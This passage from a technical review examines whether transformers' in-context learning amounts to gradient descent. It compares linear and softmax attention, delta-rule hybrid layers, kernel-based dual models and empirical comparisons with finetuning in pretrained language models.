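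A simpler test is associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs such as "A 2 B 8 C 4", is given "B" again and has to answer "8". State-space models can do very well when there is one question per list. They fall behind transformers on multi-query associative recall, a version with several questions per list that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2024. The difference matters because ordinary text often refers back to many earlier items, and the model cannot predict which ones it will need.

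The relaxed form has the same basic limitation as these models. Like the dual form, it reduces the context to one matrix, M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which stays the same size however long the context is. If the keys have d entries, M can return arbitrary values exactly for at most d keys, because any further key is a linear combination of those already stored. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the context.

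The results cannot show how much each omission contributes, because none of the models in these comparisons uses the bare relaxed form and they differ from softmax transformers in other ways too. But the results agree with single-location regression on the kind of task where softmax helps most, and they show that models with similar scores on general language tests can differ greatly in recall.

### Models that mix the two kinds of layer

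Some recent language models combine softmax attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, use about three fixed-memory layers for each softmax layer. The softmax layers keep the whole context available for recall, while the others save memory and computation on long inputs. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi Linear outperformed a comparable model with softmax attention in every layer and cut the storage for keys and values by up to 75%.

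The fixed-size layers in these models are more elaborate than relaxed linear attention. When the relaxed form reads a token with key k and value v, it simply adds to its memory:

M ← M + vkᵀ.

Qwen3-Next uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which instead updates its memory by

M ← αM + β(v − αMk)kᵀ.

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token (this β is unrelated to the one for label noise). The gate α makes older content fade. If α stays at 0.99, a contribution shrinks to 37% after 100 tokens, whereas in the relaxed form it never fades. Kimi Linear's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate gate for each entry of the key, so some kinds of information can fade faster than others.

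The expression in brackets follows the delta rule, an old method of learning from errors. The layer computes what its memory would return for the key k, then stores only the difference between that and v. Suppose a key of length 1 appears twice, first with the value 2 and then with the value 5. The relaxed form returns the sum, 7, for that key. With α and β both equal to 1, the delta rule returns the most recent value, 5. Softmax attention over these two tokens alone would return the average, 3.5, unless the keys contained information about their positions.

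Von Oswald and colleagues credit Schlag and colleagues with introducing the delta rule to linear attention in 2021. With α = 1, a delta-rule layer takes one gradient step per token on that token's squared error, starting from the result of the previous step, so the order of the examples matters. The relaxed form corresponds to a single step on all the examples together, so their order makes no difference. The theorems that a trained linear layer performs one preconditioned step do not apply to delta-rule layers without further proof.

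Both models also compute queries, keys and values with short convolutions, which blend each token with the few before it. Their fixed-size layers can therefore join neighbouring tokens, the step for which the two-layer regression network needed softmax. The delta rule and the gates use the limited memory better, but it still does not grow with the context, which is a good reason to keep some softmax layers for exact recall.

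## Can in-context learning be read as gradient descent with the softmax kept?

Softmax attention can be rewritten exactly as a gradient-descent update, whatever the layer's weights are. The rewriting alone explains little, because any sum of outer products is a gradient-descent update for some loss. Such an account explains more if it fixes the loss in advance, applies the same update to every query, and makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

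### The exponential as a dot product

For two numbers k and q, the series for the exponential is

exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2 + (kq)³/6 + …

Each term is a power of k times a power of q, so the whole sum is a dot product of two infinitely long vectors:

exp(kq) = φ(k)·φ(q), with φ(x) = (1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, …).

The same works when k and q are vectors, except that φ then also contains products of different entries. A function that equals a dot product of features in this way is called a kernel. With √d absorbed into the keys, softmax attention becomes

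output(q) = [Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ] φ(q) / Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)·φ(q).

As in relaxed linear attention, the matrix in brackets is a sum of outer products that does not depend on the query. Here it multiplies φ(q) instead of q. The denominator is a scalar that depends on the query.

### Ren and Liu's dual model

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use these features to extend the argument of the Dai paper to softmax attention. They pair the attention layer with a second, imaginary model f(z) = Wφ(z), which they call the dual model, and train it on the prompt:

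1. The question's tokens set the initial weights, W₀ = (1/D) Σ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ.
2. Each demonstration token supplies one training pair, with its key kᵢ as the input and its value vᵢ as the label.
3. The loss is ℒ(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wφ(kᵢ)).
4. One gradient step of size η adds (1/D) Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ to W₀.
5. The test input is the query q, and the prediction Wφ(q) equals the softmax output.

Only W changes. The attention layer's own weights stay fixed throughout.

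D is the softmax denominator, so it changes with the query, although Ren and Liu call it "a constant". Suppose the prompt has two demonstration tokens, with keys 1 and −1 and values 1 and 0. For the query 0, D is 2 and the output is 0.5. For the query 1, D is 3.09 and the output is 0.88. A dual model trained with D = 2 would return 1.36 for the query 1, which is more than either value in the prompt. Each query therefore needs its own loss and training run. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) reuses the theorem and also treats D as a constant.

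The denominator also includes the demonstrations, so the initial weights depend on them. W₀φ(q) is the zero-shot output multiplied by λ(q), the question's share of the attention, rather than the zero-shot output itself. Appending a 1 to every value vector avoids both problems. The dual model then learns the numerator and denominator together, with one update for all queries, and a final division gives the softmax output. But because of that division, the output is no longer the initial prediction plus a correction.

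The loss is the one that fits any linear attention layer, with φ(kᵢ) in place of kᵢ. Ren and Liu acknowledge that it has no minimum. They also derive a bound that tightens with more demonstrations, but it applies to this loss, not to the error on the task.

They needed a finite φ to check the equivalence, so they used 1,200 random features of the form exp(r·x − ½|x|²), where r is a random Gaussian vector. The product of such a feature for x and for y, averaged over r, is exp(x·y), so many of them together approximate the exponential. They trained one attention layer with these features on linear regression, gave it 15 examples, and trained the dual model on the same examples. The dual model's prediction matched the attention layer's output.

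The match confirms the algebra, but it would also hold for a layer with random weights, as Ren and Liu point out. Both sides of the comparison used the same approximate features, so the comparison did not test exact softmax attention. The layer also learned only one regression rule, because training on many gave disordered predictions. It therefore did not need to learn the rule from the prompt.

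Ren and Liu argue that their account is useful because it makes no assumptions about the weights or the prompt format and suggests ways to improve attention. One suggestion tests their account. To stop W from growing without limit, they added a penalty on its size, which in the attention layer amounts to reducing the weight on the token's own value. Layers with the penalty performed worse after training. Reversing the sign of the penalty, which rewards large weights, sped up training and gave a final result comparable to the ordinary layer's. They explain this by the rank of the attention matrix, which is unrelated to the dual model's loss. Two other changes, applying a small network to the keys and giving the least relevant tokens negative weights, helped slightly at suitable settings.

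### Softmax as an adaptive learning rate

The varying denominator is the main finding of *Softmax > Linear* by Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025). They study classification and choose the loss in advance, using the cross-entropy on the labels in the prompt.

Let yᵢ be a vector with a 1 for the class of example i and 0 for the other classes, and let C be the number of classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy for one example is φ(xᵢ)(pᵢ − yᵢ)ᵀ, where pᵢ contains the predicted probabilities. At zero weights, every probability is 1/C. One gradient step therefore gives the query x the class scores

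(η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − 1/C) k(xᵢ, x), where k(xᵢ, x) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

The 1/C shifts all the class scores equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. The remaining sum, (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x), is linear attention if k is the ordinary dot product.

For softmax, they use the Gaussian kernel k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−|xᵢ − x|²/2σ²). Softmax weights are proportional to this kernel when all inputs have length 1, as in the single-head kernel smoother. A softmax layer with output weight c then gives the class scores

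c Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) / Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x).

This is the same gradient step with the learning rate

η(x) = c / [(1/n) Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x)].

The learning rate is low when many examples lie near the query and high when few do. Only the step size depends on the query, and the sum over labelled examples has the same form for every query.

Suppose a prompt has 100 examples in five classes. One query has 20 examples very close to it, 12 from one class and 8 from another, and the rest are too far away to matter. A second query has only five close examples, all from one class. With c = 7.15, a value the team measured in a trained layer, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 78% for the first query and 99.7% for the second. A fixed learning rate high enough to give 99.7% for the second query would also give 99.7% for the first, despite the split vote. However, the adaptive rate makes softmax equally confident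 whether 5 or 20 nearby examples agree, although 20 are better evidence.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained single-head layers on prompts of this size. For each prompt they drew five random class vectors of length 1 and labelled each input by its nearest class vector. With five-dimensional inputs, the softmax layer and the adaptive kernel step had nearly equal loss, entropy and probability for the correct class on individual prompts. With three dimensions, they read c = 7.15 and a kernel width of σ² ≈ 0.09 from the trained weights. At that width, an example at distance 0.3 from the query counts 61% as much as one at the query itself, and an example at distance 1 counts 0.4% as much. The formula with these values closely reproduced the layer's predictions, and moderately different values made the match clearly worse.

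To find out why softmax outperforms linear attention on this task, the team removed its two advantages separately:

- **Learned width, fixed rate.** A kernel step with the best constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax layer but had a higher loss, because one rate had to suit both easy and hard queries.
- **Adaptive rate, fixed width.** A softmax layer with σ² fixed at 1 gained little from its adaptive rate. At this width, an example on the opposite side of the circle from the query still gets 14% of the maximum weight.

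The learned width therefore accounts for most of the accuracy, and the adaptive rate gives better-calibrated confidence. The fixed width was deliberately suboptimal, so the second comparison does not show how much the adaptive rate would add at other widths.

A more specific test of the account used 3,996 two-dimensional prompts with crowded and empty regions, with a query placed in the most crowded or the emptiest part of each. The best constant learning rate differed between the two kinds of query, and the adaptive rate changed in the right direction. Lowering the rate in crowded regions helps in this task because those regions usually contain several classes. It would be a disadvantage if crowding simply meant more evidence.

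The trained layer did not always match the kernel step. With ten-dimensional inputs it differed slightly, apparently because training had not finished. The value of c was still growing, and a direct search found that the best value was about 8,000. In some runs, mostly with few classes, the layer instead attended to the examples furthest from the query and subtracted their labels, like the negative heads in multi-head regression. The weights of such a layer grow with distance, so the derivation from a Gaussian kernel does not apply to it.

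It is also unclear what the term "gradient descent" adds for a single layer. The formula for the class scores is a kernel smoother multiplied by c, so "weighted vote" describes it just as well. One step from zero also doesn't identify the loss, because squared error, cross-entropy and the loss in Ren and Liu's theorem all give the same step here, up to a constant factor. The descriptions differ only from the second step on, when gradient descent on squared error must use the errors left by the first step.

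### Several steps on a chosen loss

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, study networks that take these further steps. They fix the loss as Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and apply gradient descent to the function f itself, within the space of functions that a kernel k defines. Each step changes the whole function:

f_new(x) = f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, x).

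An attention layer performs this step if it weights the tokens by k and its value matrix multiplies the label slot by −r. The label slots then contain the remaining errors, which the next layer uses, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The steps are ordinary gradient descent on a linear model if the kernel is the dot product, and they fit non-linear functions if it is the exponential. The softmax version divides the sum by Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x), so it is close to functional gradient descent but not identical.

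This account predicts which attention formula suits which data. Suppose that the labels come from a Gaussian process, meaning that they are jointly Gaussian with covariance k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Let K be the matrix of these covariances for the examples, y the vector of their labels, and k_x the covariances between the examples and the query. With a small enough step r, the errors after ℓ layers are (I − rK)^ℓ y. The predictions add up to

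k_x · r[I + (I − rK) + (I − rK)² + …] y,

which tends to k_x·K⁻¹y, the best possible prediction. With enough layers, attention that uses the same kernel as the data is therefore optimal.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by training networks with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on data from three matching processes. Among the non-softmax networks, the one whose formula matched the data had the lowest error. On the exponential data, softmax did better than the matching exponential with three layers and at least six examples. Its advantage shrank with depth, and with six examples the exponential was ahead from five layers on. They suggest that softmax makes faster progress per layer but uses the examples less efficiently. The prediction held for deep networks but was wrong about which shallow network would be best.

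They also proved that the weights for functional gradient descent are a stationary point of the training loss, under symmetry assumptions about the data and with part of the value matrix set to zero. Without the restriction on the value matrix, the stationary point also transforms the inputs between steps, much as GD++ does. Training reached such weights in their experiments. A related result covers softmax layers, but with the normalised step. Unlike the dual model, this account could have failed, because training might have led to different weights.

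### Context as a change to the next layer

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, place the update in the feed-forward network after attention. Let a be the attention output for the query token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. They look for a matrix M that makes up for removing the context:

(W + M)a = Wa′, or Ma = W(a′ − a).

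The smallest such matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|².

The weight update is a single outer product, so it has rank one. If the block has a skip connection around the feed-forward network, the network's final bias also has to change by a′ − a. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs with the context matched the outputs with these changes to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks, where the weight update still has rank one.

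The derivation uses no property of attention, so it holds for softmax attention, linear attention or a recurrent network, with trained or random weights. Computing M requires a′, so the context has to pass through the attention layer before the patch can replace the context.

A patch that is exact for one query may be useless for another. Suppose W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). The smallest patch maps (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to zero. It therefore has no effect on a second query whose attention output without context is (0, 1), even if the context should have changed the result. Another rank-one patch also maps (1, 0) to (0, 2) but maps (0, 1) to (0, 10). Both are exact for the first query. Dherin and colleagues prove that many such patches exist and select the smallest, but the model's output for the first query gives no reason to prefer it.

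The patch changes as each context token arrives, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as gradient steps. They concede that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way with a suitable linear loss. In their view, the result is informative because the gradient measures how much each new token changes the attention output. They recover a predetermined least-squares loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, so their link to a task loss still depends on removing the softmax.

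Part of their empirical evidence comes from a comparison with finetuning. They gave a transformer trained on regression a growing number of examples and computed the implicit patch. Separately, they trained its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The identity alone could not provide this evidence about the task, but the comparison covers only a model already trained to do regression.

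Dherin and colleagues also propose comparing architectures by the size of the updates. With attention, the updates shrank smoothly towards zero as the context grew, while with a recurrent network they stayed unstable. Their paper offers this difference as an explanation for why recurrent networks learn less well in context. But softmax attention is an average, and one more token changes an average of 100 less than an average of 10, even when the weights are random. Shrinking updates are also not necessary for learning. In relaxed linear attention, each example's contribution does not depend on how many came before, yet trained linear layers learn regression in context.

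In a more demanding experiment, Dherin and colleagues looked for one patch that works for all queries. They computed the exact patches for up to 100 queries with the same context, fitted a single matrix to them by least squares, and tested it on 100 new queries. With few fitting queries, the matrix did poorly on new ones, but with more, its accuracy approached that of the model with the full context. Unlike the exact patch, this one could have failed, so its success means that the context's effect had a form that carried over between queries.

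The model was a single block trained on linear regression, a task where a fixed patch has a good chance of working. Softmax layers often learn something close to a gradient step on this task, so the context changes their output almost linearly in the query, and one matrix can reproduce a linear change. A layer that looks up the example matching its query would be a harder test, because its output is far from linear in the query.

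## Does the linear-attention account describe pretrained language models?

Dai and colleagues removed the softmax to derive their account of in-context learning, but they tested it on pretrained GPT models that use softmax attention. They compared in-context learning with finetuning but did not compare softmax attention with its relaxed form, so their results can support the conclusion of the derivation but not the approximation used to reach it.

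### Four comparisons with finetuning

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. To make finetuning resemble in-context learning, they updated only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step on each of up to 32 demonstrations, in the same order and format as in the prompt. They tuned the finetuning learning rate on the validation data. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets.

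| Model | No demonstrations | Restricted finetuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 55.4% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 54.4% | 67.5% | 76.5% |

If in-context learning is a form of finetuning, it is much more effective than the finetuning in this comparison. On SST2, a set of film reviews, finetuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning raised it to 92.7%.

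The team then used four measures of similarity:

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores on the question's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
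| Rank correlation of attention to demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

The first measure takes the examples that a model got wrong without demonstrations and right after finetuning, and calculates the percentage that it also got right with demonstrations. A high percentage partly reflects the model's accuracy with demonstrations. On SST2, the smaller model was wrong on 29.5% of examples without demonstrations and on 7.3% with them, so in-context learning must have corrected at least three quarters of the errors. It is then less surprising that it made 92% of the corrections that finetuning made. The measure also leaves out the many examples that only in-context learning corrected.

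For the second measure, the team recorded each attention layer's output at the last token. They then computed the cosine between the change that demonstrations made to this output and the change that finetuning made. A cosine of 0.186 is well above chance for long vectors, but it corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, close to a right angle.

The third measure compares the scores that the last token gives to the question's own tokens. After finetuning, these scores were more similar to those of in-context learning. Much of the increase in similarity comes from AGNews, a set of news articles. Without it, the average similarity rises only from 0.375 to 0.431 for the smaller model and from 0.391 to 0.423 for the larger one.

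The last measure compares two rankings of the demonstration tokens. One is by the attention they receive during in-context learning, and the other is by the dot product between each token's query vector, recorded during finetuning, and the query vector of the last token. A coefficient of 0.193 means the rankings order about 60% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Both rankings may simply favour tokens that resemble the last token, and a comparison with random weights cannot rule this out.

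Dai and colleagues consider these results strong evidence for implicit finetuning.

### Momentum attention

The team also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Many optimisers use momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Since the dual form treats attention values as gradients, the team added a decaying sum of past values to softmax attention:

output at position t = softmax attention + Σᵢ η^(t−i) vᵢ,

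where i runs over the earlier positions and η is between 0 and 1. They trained two language models with 350 million parameters, one with this term and one without. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, the term lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) from 15.14 to 15.02. Average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%.

These gains are weak evidence for the theory. The extra term gives more weight to recent tokens, and Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a recency bias helped language models. They did not compare the term with another way of favouring recent tokens. They also compared only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

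In the dual form, token i contributes the outer product vᵢkᵢᵀ to the weights, so momentum, as a decaying sum of past gradients, would add Σᵢ η^(t−i) (kᵢ·q) vᵢ to the output. The team's term is not momentum in this sense, because it contains neither the keys nor the query.

### Untrained models as a control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparisons on the smaller GPT model. They found that the measure of attention outputs can indicate similarity where there is none.

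The problem is that Dai and colleagues rescaled every output to length 1 before computing the changes. Let z be the output without demonstrations. Add to it two unrelated random vectors, r and r′, each of length √3|z| and at right angles to z and to each other. Both new outputs have length 2|z|, so after rescaling the two changes are

(r − z) / 2|z| and (r′ − z) / 2|z|.

Both vectors contain −z, so their cosine is |z|²/(4|z|²) = ¼ even though r and r′ are unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.15 for random vectors of the same length as z. When Deutch and colleagues skipped the rescaling, the average similarity on the six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

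They also revised the measure of attention scores so that it compares only how each kind of learning changes the scores. The original measure compares whole sets of scores, so the scores the model had before either kind of learning can dominate the result.

Their most important control was a model with random weights. Such a model has not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity to finetuning must come from the architecture or from the text that both procedures share. The table averages their results over five datasets.

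| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and LayerNorm, other weights random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The attention outputs therefore provide no evidence that pretraining teaches a model to imitate finetuning. The attention scores are less clear. Deutch and colleagues report that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, but the trained model had the better attention-score results on three of the five datasets. They also note that both measures assume a correspondence in every layer, so they could miss one that involves only some layers.

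### Information from later layers

Finetuning and in-context learning also differ in which layers can influence a given layer. During in-context learning, a layer's output depends only on the layers before it. In ordinary finetuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers after it, because the error signal travels backward from the model's final prediction.

Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent without this difference. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, with the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and updates the layer using only the error of that prediction. On the six datasets, this raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, although both measures fell on AGNews.

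The improvement may come only from larger updates. The new method produced larger gradients, and the team kept the old settings for both methods, so they could not rule this out. The similarities are also still low.

A poor match with finetuning does not contradict the regression results, because gradient descent trains a different model in each case. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the attention layer trains a small, implicit linear model, and each layer needs only the labels and errors in its input tokens. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with training the transformer itself. A pretrained model might do something like the first kind of training without doing the second.

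### The order of the demonstrations

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not full-batch gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with finetuning by full-batch gradient descent, SGD or Adam. Results were similar for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

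Deutch and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to gradient descent on one example at a time, which Dai and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues tested SGD and Adam, but their results only partly answer this reply. They trained models for up to 200 passes over the examples, checked them every 20 passes, and found that the order of the examples mattered less as training went on. Order should matter more after a single pass, which is the setting Dai and colleagues studied.

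Linear attention itself is also compatible with sensitivity to the order of demonstrations. A single relaxed layer ignores order only if the keys and values are fixed. In a language model, each demonstration attends to the earlier ones, and the keys contain information about position. Reordering therefore changes the keys and values, with or without a softmax.

### Output distributions and weights

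Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's ten most probable next tokens under in-context learning with those after finetuning on the demonstrations. They finetuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. In both cases, the overlap was smaller than between two in-context runs with differently ordered demonstrations.

This shows that in-context learning differs from the versions of finetuning that the researchers tried. But finetuned models with different learning rates and training times also tended to agree poorly with one another, so a low overlap can't show that in-context learning differs from every form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that they could not test every subset of weights, and that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis.

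The stronger evidence is that finetuning needs far more data than in-context learning. Finetuning on eight demonstrations reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST2. With 512 demonstrations, it reached 69% and 75%, comparable to in-context learning with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may use demonstrations to recognise a task that the model already knows from pretraining. This would also explain the accuracy gap in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

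Their criticism of the weight constructions is less convincing. For LLaMA's token size, von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would each have 4,096 non-zero entries out of about 67 million, whereas the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token vectors and adjusting the weight matrices to match would replace the zeros with non-zero values without changing what the layer computes.

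Shen and colleagues also ask how a trained model could learn the factor η/n in the construction, since the number of examples n varies from prompt to prompt. This dependence on prompt length is a known problem with relaxed linear attention that softmax attention does not have.

### Tests on newer models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the linear-attention argument to learning from scores. They prompt the model with eight of its earlier outputs, each with a score, and ask for a better one. They prove that a linear attention layer can weight each output by its score rᵢ. This resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of outputs in proportion to their rewards. With similar weight matrices, a softmax layer weights the outputs by exp(rᵢ/τ) instead, where τ is a temperature.

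In tests of five models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, outputs with higher scores gained more probability on GSM8K (mathematics problems) and DROP (reading comprehension), with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to about zero, so the models used the scores. But a rank correlation cannot distinguish linear from softmax weighting, because rᵢ and exp(rᵢ/τ) put the outputs in the same order.

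Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the changes in probability with those from one REINFORCE step on the same outputs. The cosine similarity was above 0.45, much higher than in Dai and colleagues' comparison of attention outputs. But each vector has only eight entries, and two methods that raised the probability of all eight outputs would have a high cosine similarity regardless of how they used the scores.

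Similar attention weights are also weak evidence of similar learning, because attention can change a great deal without a matching change in what the model learns from its prompt. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) finetuned a model to make its attention respond more strongly to a change of demonstrations. Its attention patterns for matching and mismatched demonstrations became almost completely different, but the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt stayed near zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 37.1% to 27.9%.

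### How far real heads are from the linear regime

A more direct test is to replace the softmax in a trained model and leave everything else unchanged. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski did this in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) for ten language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and ran their most detailed tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

One test made each token's weight proportional to how far its score lay above the lowest score in the context. Apart from rounding to 32 levels, these weights are

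(sᵢ − s_min) / Σⱼ (sⱼ − s_min) = (1/L) [1 + (sᵢ − s̄)/(s̄ − s_min)].

This is the first-order expansion of softmax with the slope changed so that no weight is negative. Unlike the relaxed form, it keeps the average value, the centring and the division by prompt length. Even so, using it throughout Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a loss 8.33 nats per token higher than using exponential weights with the same rounding, which multiplies perplexity by about 4,000. The rounded exponential weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

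The formula may explain why the damage is so severe. If the average score is halfway between the lowest and the highest, the top token gets exactly twice the average weight, however widely the scores are spread. Among 1,000 tokens, that is 0.2% of the total weight, so a head can no longer single out one token to read.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the softmax in one layer at a time. They kept only the tokens with above-average scores and compared softmax weights on these tokens with equal weights. Equal weights raised the loss at all 28 layers, so every layer uses differences among its higher-scoring tokens to some extent. The comparison doesn't show whether a first-order correction would be enough in some layers.

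In another test, dropping the lower-scoring half of the tokens in every head raised perplexity by only 0.13%. When scores are close together, that half holds nearly half of the attention weight, so the small increase suggests that scores are far apart in the heads that matter most for the model's predictions. These heads depend on the general shape of the exponential rather than its exact values. Rounding the scores to 32 levels, with finer steps near the highest score, raised perplexity by less than 1% in all ten models.

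*Learning Less Is More* gives a bound that makes the conflict with small scores explicit. According to *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a head that puts a share 1 − ε of its weight on one of N tokens needs scores that span at least

ln[(N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε].

For 90% of the weight on one of 1,000 tokens, the span is about 9.1, whereas the first-order expansion requires differences well below 1.

Heads vary, however, in how much their attention needs to depend on the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with their fixed averages raised perplexity by only about 0.2%. Most of these heads were in early layers and spread their attention widely. Even these heads fit the relaxed form poorly, because they mainly supply an average of the values, which the relaxed form omits.

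Normalisation seems to matter less than the exponential when a model can adapt to the change during training. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* describes Llama 2 models trained from scratch with the sum in the softmax denominator replaced by a vector norm. Their loss closely followed that of models with standard softmax.

Trained softmax heads can also be converted to kernelised linear attention, but deleting the softmax is not enough. In experiments with RoBERTa, an older pretrained transformer, *Flexformer* (2026) finds that fixed feature maps designed to approximate the exponential severely reduce performance, even after finetuning. Feature maps trained to reproduce the original attention weights nearly restore it. *STILL* (2026) instead keeps softmax for the highest-scoring tokens and uses linear attention for the rest.

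These replacement tests show that the relaxed form, which Dai and colleagues used to approximate pretrained models, is not a good numerical approximation to a typical one. The tests measure language modelling or text classification, not in-context learning specifically, and they don't show that a model trained with linear attention from the start would fail.

### Applications to recommendation and prompting

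*Decoding Recommendation Behaviors of In-Context Learning LLMs Through Gradient Descent* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient-descent account to improve prompts for product recommendation. The language model receives a user's history and some demonstrations, and generates a ranked list of items. The analysis starts from the dual form of linear attention but restores softmax's exponential with random features, as Ren and Liu did. It also includes the rotations that many language models use to encode position.

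They score a set of demonstrations by how quickly training on it moves the dual model towards the correct item. Their method has the language model write new demonstrations from the user's data, then refines these with additions to the prompt based on two standard training techniques, perturbation and regularisation. It outperformed the other recommendation methods they tested on three Amazon datasets.

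The theory keeps the softmax, so this success does not test the relaxed approximation. It is also weak evidence for the gradient-descent account, since generating and refining demonstrations could help for many other reasons. A better test would score the same demonstrations with and without the softmax and check which set of scores better predicts recommendation quality.

In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) study linear attention itself on regression tasks whose rules have a non-zero average, the case for which Zhang, Wu and Bartlett added a feed-forward stage. They prove that adding heads does not in general let linear attention match one gradient step on these tasks. To solve this, they put an initial guess in the query's label slot, so that attention only has to correct it.

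Adding an initial guess to the prompts of pretrained language models improved their performance on a semantic similarity task, so the linear theory suggested a useful change to the prompt. But a softmax model can also use a guess from the prompt and adjust it, so the improvement doesn't show that attention in the pretrained models is close to linear.
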